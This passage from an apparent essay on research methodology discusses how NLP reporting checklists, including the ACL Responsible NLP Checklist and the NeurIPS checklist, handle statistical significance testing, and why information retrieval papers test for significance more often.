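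The question does not ask for a significance test. The guidance suggests calculating error bars from runs with different random seeds, or putting a confidence interval around a score such as accuracy. Both are useful, but neither measures the noise in one system's gain over another on the same items, so an author could follow the advice and still leave readers unable to tell whether the gain is significant. A separate question asks for the number of test examples, because a small difference may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one. This helps readers roughly judge significance, but they would also need to know how often the systems disagree.

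The checklist is also lenient. Authors can answer "no" without being rejected for it if they explain why, although reviewers may take the answers into account. Authors who systematically give neither an explanation nor the relevant section of the paper face rejection without review. The checklist has no question about releasing system outputs, which would let later researchers run a paired test without rebuilding the systems. This omission seems serious because many translation papers copy scores.

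NeurIPS comes closer to asking for a test. In its 2025 checklist, it asks authors whether they report error bars or other appropriate information about statistical significance, but they can answer yes with error bars alone.

The main recent change in NLP is the decision to publish completed checklists with accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that this would apply to EMNLP 2025 and later conferences of the ACL and its sister organisations. Magnusson and colleagues had recommended publication in the hope that it would make authors more accountable.

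The first published EMNLP checklists suggest that many authors still fill them in carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of them. Among papers in the main programme, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or no longer than about ten words. This figure probably overstates the problem, since short explanations can be adequate. In 15.5% of main-programme papers, the authors contradicted themselves, for example by answering "no" to a general question and "yes" to a follow-up that depended on it. The questions on experiments had the lowest share of short or empty explanations.

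Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether the sections that authors cited contained what they claimed, but they released a dataset that links the answers to the text of those sections. Researchers could use it to count how many authors who answered "yes" on descriptive statistics reported a test or an interval for a gain, and how many only stated that they had done a single run.

Bean and colleagues also offer an interactive checklist for people who create language-model benchmarks, but their survey ends in 2024, too early to show any effect from it. None of these studies counted significance tests before and after a new tool, guideline or rule, so there is no good evidence that any of the remedies has made testing more common.

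### Why retrieval researchers test more

Papers in information retrieval report significance tests far more often than NLP papers do. Written rules do not seem to be the reason, because the journal that has such rules did hardly better than the main conference.

Part of the reason may be practical. Retrieval researchers have a score for every query, so they can use a simple t-test, and they often have only a few dozen queries, which makes the noise hard to ignore. But many NLP researchers measure accuracy, which is just as easy to test, and some NLP benchmarks are equally small.

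Habit may therefore matter more than convenience. Sakai thought that retrieval authors copy the practices of papers they have read, and Libovický's explanation for translation also relies on copying. If both are right, a few prominent NLP papers that test their main comparison and release their outputs might do more to spread the practice than another checklist question. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check whether authors who cite papers with tests are more likely to report tests themselves.
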